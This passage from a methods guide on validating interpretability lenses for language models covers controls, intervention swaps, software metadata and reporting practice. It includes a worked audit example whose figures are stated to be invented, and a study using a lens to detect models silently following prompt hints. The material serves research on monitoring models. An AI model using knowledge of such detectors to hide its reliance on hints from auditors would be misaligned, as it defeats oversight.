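A second control is to apply the lens to unrelated prompts, or to the same text without the part that should produce the concept. When Gurnee and colleagues asked models to think about something while copying a sentence, they also had them copy it without that instruction. The concept almost never appeared in the readings without the instruction, so the sentence alone couldn't explain its presence. It sometimes appeared when they told the model to ignore it, so a word in the reading doesn't show whether the model is following or resisting an instruction.

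Counting the distinct top tokens across prompts detects a lens that returns nearly the same list for every prompt, as the pruned lens on GPT-2 did. A high count does not by itself show that a lens works, because random noise also produces many different words.

A lens can also be compared with a method that uses only the text. A commenter on Nanda's review used a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model silently followed a hint in its prompt. The detector scored 0.746 and a simple word-count method scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the commenter had set in advance. On matching prompts without hints, the lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter calls this chance level, but if the score is the usual one for detectors, chance is 0.5, which is below the interval, so the prompts themselves may have contained a little information about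 the labels.

### 7. Change what the lens read

The first six tests can support the claim that a lens reads a concept correctly. To claim that the model uses the concept, researchers need to change the state along the lens's direction and see whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

*JLence* shows why such experiments need controls. It swapped the directions for France and China while models answered questions about France. On Qwen2.5-7B, the answers changed to match China, while the answer to a question about Germany's capital barely changed. On Gemma-2-9B, the swap also worked for France, but it changed the answer for Germany's capital from Berlin to Beijing (probability 0.72). The direction for France in that model apparently represents something closer to "European country".

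Another control is to remove random directions. When *JLence* removed 40 directions associated with the Jacobian lens from Gemma-2-9B, performance on multi-step reasoning fell by 35.6%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by 31.8%, so the first result is little evidence that reasoning depends on the lens's directions in particular.

This result differs from what Gurnee and colleagues found on Claude. *JLence* attributes the difference mainly to model size, but the choice of directions could also explain it. *JLence* used a fixed set of directions, while Gurnee and colleagues chose the strongest ones at each position.

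A swap can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason, by changing more than the concept being tested. In the same small models, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the answer about which language a passage was in, but it also made the models continue the passage in French. On Sonnet 4.5, the continuation stayed in Spanish.

A model may use a concept even if an intervention has no effect, as the experiment on Ouro showed. If an intervention has an effect and the controls don't, this is good evidence that the direction matters on those prompts, but it doesn't show that the lens finds everything the model uses.

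### A worked example

Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether a model fine-tuned for medical conversations recognises a dangerous dose before it replies. The auditor plans to use an existing Jacobian lens that was fitted on the 32-layer base model.

The auditor writes 50 two-step questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly, such as which fluid comes from the organ that hepatitis attacks. The answer is "bile" and the intermediate concept is "liver". The final-layer check passes. All the numbers in this table are invented:

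| Measurement | Layer 14 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| D²/d for the fine-tuned model's states (held-out base states: 1.1) | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| KL from output, word frequencies | 6.8 bits | 6.8 bits |
| KL from output, borrowed lens | 7.4 bits | 1.3 bits |
| KL from output, refitted lens | 7.2 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Concept in top ten, logit lens | 16% | 78% |
| Concept in top ten, borrowed lens | 22% | 82% |
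| Concept in top ten, refitted lens | 68% | 84% |
| Shuffled concept in top ten, borrowed lens | 8% | 2% |
| Different top token, borrowed and refitted lens | 71% | 11% |
| Different top token, two refitted lenses | 9% | 7% |
| Successful swaps, borrowed lens | 14% | 6% |
| Successful swaps, refitted lens | 52% | 6% |
| Successful swaps, random directions | 2% | 2% |

The borrowed lens passes at layer 28. It finds the concept about as often as the refitted lens does, rarely shows a shuffled concept, and usually has the same top token as the refitted lens. But it finds only two more concepts than the logit lens, so the auditor could use the logit lens at that layer instead.

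At layer 14, the refitted lens detects the concept three times as often as the borrowed lens, so the information is there and the borrowed lens usually misses it. Sampling noise can't explain this gap, because the outputs of the two lenses differ far more than those of two refits.

Two of the measurements would have misled the auditor if used alone. The states are less familiar at layer 28, where the borrowed lens works, than at layer 14, where it doesn't. At layer 14, the borrowed and refitted lenses are almost equally far from the output, even though the refitted lens is much better at finding concepts.

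If the borrowed lens shows an organ at layer 28 on a similar question, the state there probably contains information about that organ. But the auditor can't claim that the model uses the concept at that layer, because swaps there hardly ever change the answer. The model may already have computed its answer by then.

At layer 14, the auditor should not interpret the borrowed lens's words or treat a missing word as meaningful. The refitted lens supports the stronger claim that the model represents the organ at this layer and uses it to answer many of these questions. Without the refit, the auditor could not tell whether the borrowed lens rarely found the concept at layer 14 because the lens missed it or because the model did not represent it there.

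The question about dangerous doses is still open, because the test covered organs in short factual questions and the audit concerns warnings in conversations. To test the lens on words such as "overdose", the auditor needs prompts with safe and dangerous doses of the same medicines.

### Why there is no universal threshold

Even a lens with known error rates can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. The earlier formula for a missing word used the prior probability p, the lens's hit rate s and its false-report rate f. When the word does appear, the probability that the concept is present becomes

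p s / [ p s + (1 − p) f ]

In the invented results at layer 28, s is 82% and f is 2%. If p is 50%, a matching word raises the probability to 98%. If the auditor is scanning thousands of transcripts for something present in 1% of them, a matching word raises it only to 29%. That would be useful for choosing transcripts to check, but not enough to support an accusation against a model.

The error rates are also uncertain. One false match in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 10%, which would lower the 29% to 8%.

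Thresholds for individual measures have the same problem, since a D²/d of 2 may be harmless at one layer and serious at another. *Surrogate Fidelity*, which studies when findings about one model apply to another, argues that such measures should be specific to a dataset and a claim. Researchers can still set a threshold for their own purpose, preferably before they see the results.

### What the software checks and records

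*jacobian-lens* returns the model's own logits along with the lens's, and the bottom row of its display shows the model's output. This makes it easy to compare the lens with the output, but the user still has to choose the right model and run the other tests.

The software for tuned lenses can identify a model by a hash, a short code computed from the model's unembedding (Tuned Lens, *tuned_lens.nn.unembed*). Two checkpoints with the same unembedding have the same hash even if all their other layers differ, so a matching hash doesn't show that a lens fits the model.

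In May 2023, levmckinney's change *Remove broken unembeding hashes* left only 6 of 28 published lens files with an unembedding hash. The files for LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B list the same hash, so either the two models share an unembedding or one entry is wrong. In both cases, the hash can't be used to tell the models apart. Every file records the model's name, width and number of layers, but half give no model revision, and eight have neither a revision nor a hash.

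Combining software can cause normalisation errors. Some interpretability programs, such as TransformerLens, fold the final normalisation's learned scales into the unembedding by default. In the guide to using Tuned Lens with TransformerLens, this folding is turned off because the lens applies the final normalisation itself.

People who publish Jacobian lenses record different details about them. Miru Tracer asks contributors for the exact model and revision, the number of prompts, any unusual settings or corpus, and whether the fit converged. It warns that two models with the same shape can't necessarily share a lens. solarkyle's *jspace lenses* gives a revision and prompt count for each of five models, and includes a separately fitted lens for a modified version of Gemma. *DAPO Math Jacobian matrices* states that its matrix 0 belongs to the output of the first layer and that its last matrix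 is the identity, which helps users avoid reading every state with a neighbouring layer's matrix.

These records help users choose the right lens and load it correctly, but they don't include how often the lens's words are correct on the user's own data.

### What a paper should report

A paper that interprets lens readings should give enough detail for others to repeat them and judge what they cover:

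- the exact source and target models, including revisions, and whose normalisation and head the readings use
- the tokenizer, layer numbering and target layer, with the result of the final-layer check
- the type of lens and the text used to fit it, including the number of sequences, their length, and any positions left out
- the layers, positions and kinds of state read, whether the researchers chose them in advance, and how far these states lie from the fitting states
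- scores at each layer for the lens and the baselines, on held-out states from the target
- pass@k with the number of prompts, how the researchers chose them, and whether the target answered them correctly
- disagreement between refits on the same corpus, on another corpus and, if possible, on the target
- results of the shuffled and unrelated-prompt controls, and the number of distinct top tokens
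- any interventions, including their size, the controls, and the cases in which they failed

A short statement can cover several of these items. *REVEAL* (2026), which studies the behaviour of AI agents, says that it uses the published lens fitted for each model and doesn't refit it on its agent data. Readers can tell from this that the lens matches the model, but not how accurate it is on agent transcripts.
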